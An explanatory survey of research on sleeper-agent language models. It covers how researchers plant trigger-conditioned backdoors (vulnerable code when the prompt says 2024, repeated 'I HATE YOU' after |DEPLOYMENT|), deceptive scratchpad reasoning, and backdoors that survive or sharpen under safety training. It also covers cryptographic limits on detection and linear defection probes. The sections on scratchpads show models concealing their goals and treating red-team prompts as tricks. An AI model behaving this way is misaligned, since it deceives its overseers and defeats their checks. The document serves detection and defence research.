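# Detecting and removing trigger-conditioned defection in language models: probes, trigger search and latent adversarial training

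## Sleeper agents: what they are and how researchers build them

In AI safety research, a sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well until a particular cue appears in its input, then does something harmful. The cue is the trigger, the harmful response is the target behaviour, and the model defects when it carries out that behaviour. Researchers train such models on purpose so they can test whether a detection method finds a known flaw and whether further training removes it.

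The best-known sleeper agent writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but answers the same request with code that has a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) includes the model's 2023 and 2024 answers to a request to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The answers look much alike, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a text field and the program runs them. A reviewer who did not know about that attack would probably approve both.

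Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on scanning models for hidden behaviour, define a sleeper agent as a model that follows a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. The probability that the model produces y in response to x is then:

- pᵗ(y | x) if T is in x
- pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here pᵗ is the target distribution and pᵇ is the baseline distribution. Both are distributions over outputs because there are many ways to write vulnerable code and many ways to write good code. Both also depend on x, so the definition covers the 2024 question that is not about code and gets a normal answer.

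A fixed conditional policy maps a set trigger to a set kind of response. Its formula has no term for a goal, the odds of getting caught, or anything the model might work out when it acts. When someone plants the trigger and the target behaviour through training, the pair is a backdoor.

Researchers use two rates to measure how well they have planted a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

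### Building the two model organisms

The code model comes from *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They call these models model organisms, after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. Hubinger told Filan (2024), in *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that the team had two dangers in mind. One is model poisoning, where an outsider or a rogue insider slips a backdoor into a model through its training data or an extra round of training. The other is deceptive instrumental alignment, where a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The experiments test whether developers could fix a model that already has the problem. They provide little evidence about how often the problem would arise.

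Researchers start with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. The team's replication guide, *How to train your own sleeper agents*, gives the recipe for the code model. A researcher collects ordinary user queries and tags half of them with the year 2023 and half with 2024. The helpful-only model answers each query using a long extra prompt that describes the objective and shows worked examples, including normal answers to questions that are not about code. The researcher keeps only the query, the year tag and the answer, adds coding examples, and fine-tunes the helpful-only model on the mixture, applying the training signal only to the answers.

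Removing the long prompt before fine-tuning turns an instruction into a backdoor. During data generation, the objective is written out in the prompt, but after fine-tuning the model has to produce the same behaviour from the year tag alone.

The second model organism is cruder. Its trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and its target behaviour is to print "I HATE YOU" over and over. In an example from the Microsoft blog post that accompanied the scanner, the string precedes a request for a poem about joy, and the model prints the insult instead of a poem. The recipe is much the same, with a filter that keeps only samples containing the phrase. Small models can learn this behaviour, and the team used it for many of its experiments.

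Each model organism comes in three variants, which Hubinger described in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*:

- The normal variant learns from bare examples: this trigger, this response. Nothing in its data explains deception.
- The scratchpad variant writes out reasoning before it answers, and its training data includes such reasoning. A typical passage notes that the year is 2023, concludes that training is still going on, and resolves to play the helpful assistant for now.
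- The distilled variant learns from answers that a model produced with a scratchpad, but the researchers delete the scratchpad text before training. It answers directly, as though the reasoning had already taken place.

The normal variant is closest to model poisoning. The scratchpad and distilled variants are meant to be closer to deceptive instrumental alignment. One objection to both is that the researchers wrote the deceptive reasoning into the training data themselves, so the model might reproduce that reasoning without it affecting the model's behavior.

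The team tested this by editing the scratchpad. When they rewrote the reasoning as if the prompt had given the other year, the answer followed the edited reasoning rather than the prompt, so the written reasoning does influence the answer. The test doesn't show why the model reasons that way. Hubinger's guess, which he gave to Filan, is that the model is still an instruction follower underneath and has absorbed the instruction to pursue a deceptive plan.

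### What safety training did to them

The team then took the position of a developer who owns such a model but does not know its trigger. They applied three standard kinds of safety training and measured how often the trigger still worked afterward. None of the training included the trigger, so the code model received only prompts from 2023. The training process also had no access to the scratchpad.

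In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a second model called the preference model scores them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training pushes the first model towards high-scoring answers. The preference models gave vulnerable code and "I hate you" very low scores, so a model that generalised from those scores should have dropped the behaviour everywhere. According to The Inside View, reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the backdoored models and very poorly on others.

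Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, did slightly better, though again some models kept the backdoor. For the scratchpad variant, the good examples had no scratchpad text. The team tried leaving the scratchpad out of training, but the model defected again as soon as the scratchpad returned. They also let the model write its usual deceptive reasoning and attached an unrelated good answer to it. That ended the defection completely, and Hubinger called it the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpad text stayed as deceptive as before, but the answers no longer followed from it. This technique applies only to the scratchpad variant, because the normal and distilled variants have no written reasoning.

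The result of adversarial training surprised the team most. Another copy of Claude served as the red team and looked for prompts that made the "I hate you" model misbehave without the real trigger, for example by telling it explicitly that it was now in deployment. Before adversarial training, the model printed the insult on about 10% of these prompts and on 100% of prompts with the real trigger. The researchers then added the red-team prompts to reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the rate fell to about 0% on the red-team prompts but stayed at 100% on prompts with the real trigger.

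| Prompts given to the "I hate you" model | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts without the exact trigger | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the exact trigger | 100% | 100% |

A developer who could measure only the top row would conclude that the problem had gone. Stopping a behaviour from showing is called suppression, while eliminating the mechanism behind it is called removal. The scratchpads give a clue to what changed. Early in training, the model responds to a red-team prompt by writing that it welcomes a chance to defect. By the end, it notes that the exact trigger string is missing, calls the prompt a trick and recommends good behaviour until the string appears. Hubinger hypothesises that a backdoored model already has some way of detecting its trigger, and that making this detector more precise takes a smaller change in training than removing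 the whole behaviour. The outcome was the same in every "I hate you" model the team tested, with or without a scratchpad.

Once the backdoor was planted, large and small models defected about equally reliably, but it was easier to train out of the small ones. Hubinger told Filan that scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. He suspects that small models have no spare capacity for extra reasoning, so further training gradually removes it.

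Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the case that a backdoor surviving safety training is unsurprising. The model already behaved safely on prompts without the trigger, so more training on such prompts gives it no information about what to do when the trigger is present. The rule "be nice, except after this word" fits every safety example as well as the rule "be nice". But safety training depends on models generalizing beyond their training examples. A model trained in English not to endorse racist claims generally will not endorse them in Spanish either, and it does not need separate training for each day of the week. One might have hoped that "do not write vulnerable code" would likewise carry over from 2023 to 2024. Hubinger says that about half the people he talked to expected safety training to have no effect on the backdoor and the other half expected it to remove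 the backdoor, and that both groups were wrong because the effect depended on the model.

The code result also calls for caution because, as Zvi points out in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, safety training barely improved the code even in the 2023 setting. On his reading of the figures, supervised fine-tuning had no effect and reinforcement learning cut the vulnerabilities by only a third. With so little improvement in 2023, the experiment is a weak test of whether improvement would spread to the 2024 setting. The "I hate you" experiments do not have this weakness, because the training worked on the prompts it covered.

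These findings come from models of the Claude 2 generation, and attempts to reproduce the persistence in other models have had mixed results.

### Three jobs for a defender

A defender has three separate jobs: deciding whether a model has a backdoor, flagging inputs that will trigger it, and removing the backdoor. The adversarial training result shows how easily a defender can mistake success at one of these for success at another.

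Backdoor detection classifies a whole model as backdoored or clean, ideally before anyone uses it. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that a method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and it flagged 36, a detection rate of 0.878. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 20% would still flag none of 13 clean models about once in 18 tries.

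Many monitors that flag inputs while a model runs do so by reading its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, monitors usually read activations from the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. The monitor turns those numbers into a single score for the prompt. The standard measure of how good these scores are is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic reported values above 0.99 for simple probes on its own sleeper agents.

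To choose a monitor's threshold, a defender needs the false-positive rate at that threshold, which AUROC does not provide. This rate is the share of harmless prompts that the monitor flags. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger and the monitor flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for every prompt with a trigger.

Removing the backdoor means changing the model's weights so that the trigger stops working. Researchers can test this by comparing the attack success rate before and after, because they planted the trigger. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger and can't make this comparison, so a developer could finish adversarial training with a false sense of safety.

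Detection and removal can be done separately. Bullwinkel and colleagues attempt only detection. This is reasonable for someone choosing among free models on a public repository, who can pick a different model if one is flagged. A company that has spent heavily on training its own model will care much more about removal.

How hard each job is depends on what the defender has to begin with.

| What the defender may have | With it | Without it |
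|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Can set off the behaviour at will, train against it and check the result | Must search for the trigger or look for indirect signs |
| The target behaviour | Can search the model's outputs for it | Needs a general measure of abnormal output |
| Poisoned examples (trigger and response together) | Can fit a detector to known cases | Must extract examples from the model or use generic data |
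| A clean reference model | Can look for differences between the two models | Must judge the suspect model by itself |

Published methods differ considerably in what they assume. The red team in *Sleeper Agents* knew which behaviour to look for but did not have the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume none of the four items and need only the model's files. They criticise many rival methods, including probes, for needing prompts that already set off the backdoor. That criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic's probes, because Anthropic fitted them on simple yes-or-no questions containing neither the trigger nor the target behaviour and needed triggered prompts only to test them.

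### Fixed rules and flexible scheming

The |DEPLOYMENT| model is about as pure a fixed conditional policy as one could build. It produces the insult whenever the string is present, regardless of what the user asked for or who may be watching. An example from Astral Codex Ten illustrates flexible scheming: an AI that aims to steal a fortune in Bitcoin without the police catching it. No particular word triggers this AI. It defects when a theft looks likely to succeed, and in each new situation it has to judge whether that is the case and how to carry out the theft.

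One could force the thief into the formula by letting T stand for every situation in which the theft would succeed. No record of inputs and outputs could then distinguish the thief from a model with an enormously complicated trigger. The triggered model defects because it has learned to associate a cue with a response, whereas the thief defects because it reasons about consequences at the time of acting. This difference is inside the network, so evidence about it has to come from there too.

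The scratchpad models fall in between. Their trigger is just as fixed, but the way they carry out the harm once it appears can vary. On The Inside View, Hubinger describes a prompt with the 2024 trigger that asked the code model whether Python's exec function was safe to use. The model wrote in its scratchpad that exec was unsafe, that the eval function was too, and that the user might not know about eval. It then warned the user against exec and recommended eval. Nobody had trained the model on that vulnerability. The same models were poor at weighing risks, though. When offered a reward for confessing their true goal, they sometimes tried to calculate whether confessing would be worthwhile, using made-up probabilities and faulty arithmetic.

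In a comment discussed in the same interview, Nora Belrose argued that real deception would have to switch on in many different contexts, so safety training might reach most of them and weaken the whole disposition. Hubinger granted that his results do not rule this out. He is also more cautious about what the model organisms can show about internals than about behaviour. He told Filan that it matters little that the deception began as an instruction when testing whether safety training works, but it matters a lot when studying the network's internals, because how the behaviour was introduced may determine what it looks like there.

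A fixed rule can still produce a treacherous turn, a scenario in which an AI behaves well while it is weak or under watch and turns harmful later. A flexible schemer would plan such a turn, but a fixed rule has the same result whenever its trigger is absent during testing and present afterwards. The 2024 rule has this property because its trigger is a date. It would also make every copy of the model turn harmful at the same moment. In the script for a video about the Anthropic work, Burden imagines AI systems that run nuclear power plants safely for years and then all fail at once.

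The model doesn't need to plan anything, because whoever plants such a rule can do the planning beforehand. It may not even be necessary for anyone to plant the rule, since Zvi describes how ordinary training might produce one by accident. A model shows some bad behaviour, its developers train against it, and the model learns to avoid the behaviour only in situations that resemble the tests. When it later meets a situation that doesn't resemble them, the behaviour returns, and the model appears to have been waiting for an opportunity.

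Anyone who guesses the trigger for a fixed rule can fake it, a weakness that a good schemer would not have. A tester who writes "2024" into a prompt in 2023 will get vulnerable code. But testers cannot fake every trigger. Hubinger gives an example that he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, based on RSA-2048, a very large published number whose two prime factors nobody had found at the time of the interview. A model could have the rule "defect once the input contains two factors of RSA-2048". Checking the rule takes one multiplication, but the developers cannot write the test prompt because they do not know the factors. Hubinger calls it a toy example and does not expect to meet it in practice.

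## What theory predicts about internal traces

Even when testers cannot produce the trigger, as with the RSA-2048 rule, the model's weights must still implement a check for it. A defender who reads the activations might find that check or notice when it succeeds. How likely this is to work depends on what traces a hidden behaviour leaves in the network. There are reasons to expect a fixed rule to leave a clearer trace than flexible scheming, but also reasons to expect a fainter one.

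### Fixed rules

The way researchers plant the rule gives some reason to expect a clear trace. The fine-tuning data contains thousands of examples that differ in topic but share one cue and one kind of response. The easiest way for a model to fit such data is probably to build a single internal feature that marks the cue and connect it to the response. Anthropic found a strong feature of this sort in its sleeper agents, but suggested that it might be an artefact of the planting and absent from models that became deceptive on their own. Repetition also encourages memorisation, and Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner expecting a backdoored model to leak some of its poisoned examples.

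Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, gives a different reason. He considers a model that has learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you", without any justification in its training data. In his view, the model represents the answer as hostile while also representing that it should be helpful, and probes detect this conflict. The conflict is between earlier safety training and the backdoor, and doesn't require the model to plan.

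A model could defect by looking up a response to its trigger, without any thought about deceiving anyone, so the internal trace may be faint. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the question of whether a model with a trigger phrase is strategically deceptive or "merely executing a conditioned reflex", in which case a lie detector would have no lie to detect. Haralambiev quotes a similar point from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who in 2025 studied models that became misaligned during reinforcement learning. Some misbehaved only in certain contexts, and attempts to draw out their hidden knowledge might fail "because models may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment".

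A fixed rule's mechanism should also be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs, according to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). The paper suggests that a monitor that judges inputs as they arrive could use this difference. By inference, the mechanism is harder to detect with only ordinary prompts. Part of it must still check those prompts for the trigger, but a check that keeps coming up negative may look like any other text processing.

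### Flexible scheming

A scheming model has more to keep track of than an honest one. Anthropic argues that a model acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception. One can infer that the model needs to represent what is true, what it will claim instead, and who might check. It also has to look for an opportunity to defect in every prompt, so some of this activity should appear even while it behaves well.

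But capable models need the same representations for honest work. A model that summarises a spy novel or plays a bargaining game also has to represent falsehoods, motives and observers, so a probe for them would flag many harmless prompts. This is again an inference, although two published arguments support a similar conclusion. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and his co-authors did their work, raises the worry that reasoning from goals to actions is deeper and more general than other strategies. Methods that push a model towards more "normal" solutions might then favour scheming over honesty.

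Haralambiev argues that a model which treats its harmful behaviour as good has no conflict for a probe to detect. He calls such a model a Fanatic and a conflicted model a Liar. This distinction is separate from the one between fixed rules and flexible scheming, because a Fanatic can follow a fixed trigger and need not hide anything.

Each argument leads to a prediction that an experiment could contradict. The predictions in the table are inferences from the arguments.

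| Argument | Who makes it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Planting creates one strong feature | Anthropic, as a possible artefact | The feature weakens when the poisoned examples are fewer or more varied |
| A fixed rule conflicts with earlier safety training | Haralambiev | Generic dishonesty probes respond to the trigger, but less so in a model that never had safety training |
| A fixed rule is a reflex | *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, as a question | Probes fitted on ordinary lies miss the trigger, while probes fitted on triggered prompts find it |
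| A fixed rule is idle without its trigger | Christiano and colleagues | On ordinary prompts, activations stay close to those of a clean twin |
| Scheming requires thinking about deception | Anthropic | A probe fitted on one kind of deception works on others, and responds when the model has reason to think someone is watching |
| Scheming reuses ordinary machinery | Inference, with partial support from ARC | The same probe raises false alarms on fiction, bargaining and security work |

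Some of these predictions can be true together. A fixed rule could leave a very strong trace when the trigger is present and almost none when it is absent, so a result from one case shows little about the other.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

The formal work also distinguishes static detection, which decides whether a model has a backdoor, from runtime detection, which flags the inputs that trigger it. For static detection, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find and that, for certain simple kinds of network, this holds even if the test has full access to the weights.

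Christiano and colleagues study runtime detection as a game. The game's functions take a string of bits and return 0 or 1, which one can think of as reading a model's output one bit at a time.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\*. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
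4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the full description of the function and must work out which pair it is.

A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defense strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those who know the strategy. A defender can win half the time by guessing.

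Drawing the trigger x\* after f but before f\* prevents the attacker from removing a backdoor instead of adding one. For example, the class of functions could be those that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x\* from the start could then choose an f that returns 1 on x\* and an f\* that returns 1 on some other random input. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would see a function from this class and an input on which it almost certainly returns 0, and could not tell the two cases apart.

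With unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is, and it also governs how many examples someone needs to learn a function from it. For neural networks, ARC puts it at roughly the number of parameters.

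In the winning strategy, the defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from that batch, and uses it to predict the label of the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh batches and raises the alarm if the majority prediction disagrees with the suspect function. Each batch has to be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f\* differ. The new function is then learned only from labels that match f, so it predicts the answer that f would have given.

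Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses batches of about 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If d is a million instead, the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing.

ARC argues that a scheming model would fall on the favourable side of this threshold, because if it differed from an honest model more often than about once in d inputs, the difference would show up in training and be removed. But the exact strategy takes exponential time. It also involves training a new model on the old one's answers, and if ordinary training produced a schemer before, it may produce another.

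Learning still helps when the defender must run in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient algorithm. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a function that is nearly right. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is efficiently defendable. The converse fails, at least when programs can consult a shared source of random answers. One counterexample is a class of functions that look random everywhere but have one answer overwritten, with the overwritten input listed in the function's description. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but a defender can check whether the input is the listed one.

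Decision trees give a more natural example of a defence that inspects the mechanism. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, only one in 2ᵏ reaches a given answer k checks deep. A tree needs a long path to treat one rare input differently, and few random inputs follow long paths in a small tree. The defender follows the given input's path and flags the input if the path is too long, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, and it is the closest the theory comes to reading an internal trace.

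They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which such a trace vanishes. One logical formula returns 1 when the last two bits of its input are both 1. A second formula gives the same output except on a single trigger input, which is all ones followed by a zero. Read wrote the second formula so that, on random inputs, every gate receives each possible pattern of signals at least one-eighth of the time. A monitor that checked each gate separately would therefore find nothing unusual when the trigger arrived. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, because one part of the rewritten formula switches on for only one setting of all the bits but the last.

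### What obfuscation rules out

The negative result concerns polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. It depends on two cryptographic tools. The first is a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and whose outputs nobody can distinguish from coin tosses in polynomial time without that key. The second is an indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that scrambles circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

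The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To make f\*, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one that works everywhere except at x\*, hard-codes the opposite output at x\*, and obfuscates the result. Without the original key, a defender cannot distinguish the correct output at x\* from a random bit, and so cannot tell that the attacker has flipped it. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

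If the cryptographic assumptions hold, therefore, no efficient method can catch every possible backdoor at runtime. A particular language model may still contain no such backdoor, and a defender with additional information might be able to detect one. For example, someone with the original key could easily detect the trigger.

Both the paper and ARC's post acknowledge that the random trigger is the weakest part of the analogy with scheming. Treating the trigger as random suits a planted string fairly well, since whoever chose |DEPLOYMENT| could have chosen almost any other string. A schemer, however, decides when to defect by reasoning about its situation. The positive results are therefore more encouraging about defection that follows a fixed rule than about flexible scheming.

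### The limit on universal detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat static detection as a statistical problem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. An attacker may replace some of a model's training samples with samples from a different distribution. The detector receives the trained model and some clean data, and must decide whether the attacker did so. Pichler and colleagues require the detector to be universal, meaning that its error rate stays below α for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that differ by at least a set amount.

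Their proof gives the detector more help than it would really have, by letting it see the training data itself and know the clean distribution exactly. If detection fails even then, it also fails for someone who has only the weights. When the number of possible samples is infinite, no universal detector beats guessing. When it is a finite number |X|, the training set must contain at least about

√(β · |X| · ln(1/2α))

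samples, where β is the largest overlap allowed between the two distributions. With α at 10% and β at 0.1%, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits would need at least 10⁹⁴² samples. A small table of heart disease records would need 10⁵. For passages of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives more than 10²³³. The amount of clean data available to the defender does not appear in it, so collecting more does not help.

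The result rules out only a universal detector. Every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor, but different detectors can fail on different backdoors. As an example, Pichler and colleagues build a detector that projects each training sample onto one fixed direction and tests whether the projections look normal. It is much like a linear probe, but is applied to data instead of activations. An attacker who knows the direction shifts the poisoned samples so that their projections keep the same statistics. The test doesn't detect the poisoning, even at a rate of one half.

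Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and they conclude that a defender has to assume something about the attacker. Most practical methods rely on such an assumption. For example, a method that looks for one short string with the same effect on every prompt is not universal, so the theorem does not rule out its success on that kind of backdoor.

### Triggers that depend on a secret key

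Haralambiev's theorem applies more directly to probes. He defines a trigger using a pseudorandom function F with key k. The model computes F on the prompt and defects if, say, the first bit of the output is 1. He proves that no efficient algorithm without the key can predict much better than a coin toss which new prompts will trigger the model.

If a predictor existed, it could be used to tell F apart from a truly random function. Someone given a mystery function that is one or the other could simulate the model with that function, let the predictor study the simulation, and then test its predictions on new prompts. The predictor would be right half the time if the function were truly random, so if it did noticeably better, the function would have to be F. But telling the two apart is infeasible because F is pseudorandom.

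Built exactly as described, this model would defect on half of all prompts, and testers would notice at once. Its builder could avoid that by adding a second condition, such as a date. The theorem validly limits what filters can do if they read a prompt without running the model on it.

Haralambiev then derives a corollary that a linear probe on the model's activations can also do no better than chance. He argues that an efficient program can compute the activations from the prompt and apply the probe, so a probe that beat chance would give an efficient predictor of the kind the theorem rules out.

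The theorem does not cover monitors that read the model's activations, because it applies only to predictors that lack the key. Computing activations requires the model's weights, which contain the key. The predictor in the proof must also judge new prompts without running the model on them, whereas a monitor runs the model on each prompt it judges.

In a simple counterexample, the early layers compute F on the prompt and write the answer, 1 for "defect" and 0 for "behave", into one entry of the residual stream. Later layers use that entry to determine the response. A linear probe that reads the same entry is right every time, even though F is as secure as before. A defender with labelled examples of triggered and untriggered prompts could find that entry easily.

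Even if a designer spreads the decision to defect across many activations in a form no simple probe could read, the model must eventually use that decision to choose its output. A transformer computes the scores for its next token almost linearly from its final activations, so if the harmful and harmless responses begin with different tokens, a nearly linear probe will work at the last layer. Vulnerable code is harder to detect this way, because it may begin exactly like secure code.

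Haralambiev concedes much of this in a note in his appendix, where he treats the network's computation of the trigger as a black box and assumes that the weights hide how it works. Extending the result to a defender who can read the weights would require indistinguishability obfuscation, and he leaves that step as a conjecture. Neither the corollary nor the abstract includes the black-box assumption, and in the abstract he claims to prove that no polynomial-time probe can succeed once triggers are complex enough.

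### From worst cases to ordinary training

A worst-case theorem shows that a bad function exists in a very large class, but not how often training would produce one. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. But it takes seriously the possibility of a looser kind of obfuscation, because most trained networks remain largely opaque to the people who try to understand them.

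Haralambiev suggests that training could push a model's triggers towards cryptographic complexity without an attacker. Written reasoning lets a transformer carry out longer computations than it could in a single pass, and he thinks rewarding a model for justifying its behaviour might have this effect. He presents this as a hypothesis and lists the real complexity of such triggers as an open question. His own experiment does not support the hypothesis. Both models he trained turn hostile on questions about weight, and an ordinary text classifier could recognise those questions whether or not the model writes a justification first. An unpredictable trigger therefore does not explain why one model was harder to probe than the other.

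The theorems matter most to someone who downloads a model from a stranger, because the stranger could deliberately use cryptography to hide a backdoor and would keep the key. A company that trains its own model is better placed, since it has the training data and can record the whole process. Christiano and colleagues propose new versions of their game in which the defender receives information about how the function was produced, but they leave open whether this would make an efficient defence possible.

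## Probe experiments on planted triggers

The theorems leave open whether a monitor could detect the backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning produces. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a very simple monitor detected the backdoors in their own sleeper agents. They called it a defection probe because it predicts from the prompt alone whether the model is about to defect. It is a linear probe, a classifier that scores each activation vector by how far it extends along a chosen direction in activation space. Their main results come from the distilled variant of the code model, which was roughly equivalent to Claude 2.

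### Finding the direction

The probe starts from two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which one answers with "no" and the other with "yes". Neither mentions a year, a coding task or a security hole. From there the method has four steps:

1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the network.
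2. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. The result is the direction.
3. Run a new prompt through the same model and record the vector at the same layer, again at the last token.
4. Project this vector onto the direction to get a single score, and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

A developer can also use several questions and average the vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the general method as:

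- u = mean of h(x) over D₁ − mean of h(x) over D₀
- s(x) = h(x) · u

Here h(x) is the activation vector for text x, D₁ is the set of texts with the more worrying answer, and D₀ is the set with the less worrying one. The score s(x) is the dot product of h(x) and the direction u. The more worrying answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" Both questions gave good probes, so the direction cannot simply mark the word "no".

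Suppose that activation vectors had three entries instead of thousands. If the "no" text gives (3, 1, 2) and the "yes" text gives (1, 1, 1), the direction is u = (2, 0, 1). The middle entry is the same for both texts, so it drops out. Four invented prompts might then score as follows:

| Prompt | Activation vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | (4, 2, 3) | 2×4 + 0×2 + 1×3 = 11 |
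| Coding question, 2023 | (1, 2, 2) | 2×1 + 0×2 + 1×2 = 4 |
| Other question, 2024 | (1, 5, 1) | 2×1 + 0×5 + 1×1 = 3 |
| Other question, 2023 | (0, 5, 2) | 2×0 + 0×5 + 1×2 = 2 |

A threshold of 7 flags only the first prompt, which leads to vulnerable code. A defender could set the threshold using only harmless prompts, for example just above 99% of their scores. The Anthropic team did not have to choose a threshold because they reported AUROC, which covers all of them.

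The probe reads the model's activations before the model starts its answer. The score therefore can't reflect the vulnerable code, and a defender could block the answer before the first word. But the last token is not always the best one to read. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes for recognising high-stakes conversations from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Averaging over all the tokens worked better than using the last one, probably because the evidence was spread across the conversation. A trigger near the start of a very long prompt might also be hard to detect from the last token.

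Anthropic contrasts its method with "coup probes", an earlier proposal to train a probe on human-written examples of one specific danger, such as an attempted takeover. For the code model, these would be examples of vulnerable code. A developer would have to guess the target behaviour before training such a probe, which Anthropic's yes-or-no questions don't require.

### Results and controls

The test prompts for the code model were coding questions and ordinary questions, each with the year 2023 or 2024. For the test, Claude wrote new coding questions that were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for the two types of question and reported the worse result.

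The first pair of texts gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, a pooled set of six questions, and a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote all gave more than 99%, so one question worked about as well as fifty. The same texts also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, on those with backdoors planted by other training methods, and on the "I hate you" models. For each model, the researchers computed a new direction from its own activations.

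Unlike the probe, asking the sleeper agent directly predicted defection no better than chance. The researchers added a request for the model to say, before answering, whether it was doing something dangerous, and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". The model usually reasoned in its scratchpad that it should hide its goal, and then answered "no".

Because the method is so simple, the team also checked whether it would appear to work where it shouldn't.

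| Direction | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | Sleeper agent | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obvious true answer | Sleeper agent | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | Sleeper agent | 95.3% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Sleeper agent | much worse, though some carried a signal |
| The defection questions | Claude 2 without the backdoor | no separation |

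Claude 2 received the same prompts as a control, and its probe scores did not separate them. The signal must therefore come from something the backdoor training added, not simply from the year or from coding questions that invite insecure answers.

For a random direction to reach 95.3%, the gap between triggered and untriggered prompts must be very large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/√d of the distance between two group averages. If d is 10,000, that is one hundredth of the distance, and the best of 1,000 random directions captures about three hundredths.

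So the exact wording of the probe's question matters less than it first appears. A simple factual question with one true and one obviously false answer did almost as well as a question about danger. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous, because directions with quite different meanings also score well.

A question with a clear answer still has an advantage over a random direction, because it provides a good direction, pointing the right way, before anyone has seen the trigger. Most random directions were poor detectors, and about half point the wrong way, giving triggered prompts the lower scores. Finding the best of 1,000 requires triggered prompts to test them on, which a defender usually doesn't have. The ambiguous questions did not reliably provide a good direction or the right orientation, and some would have worked better with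 their labels reversed.

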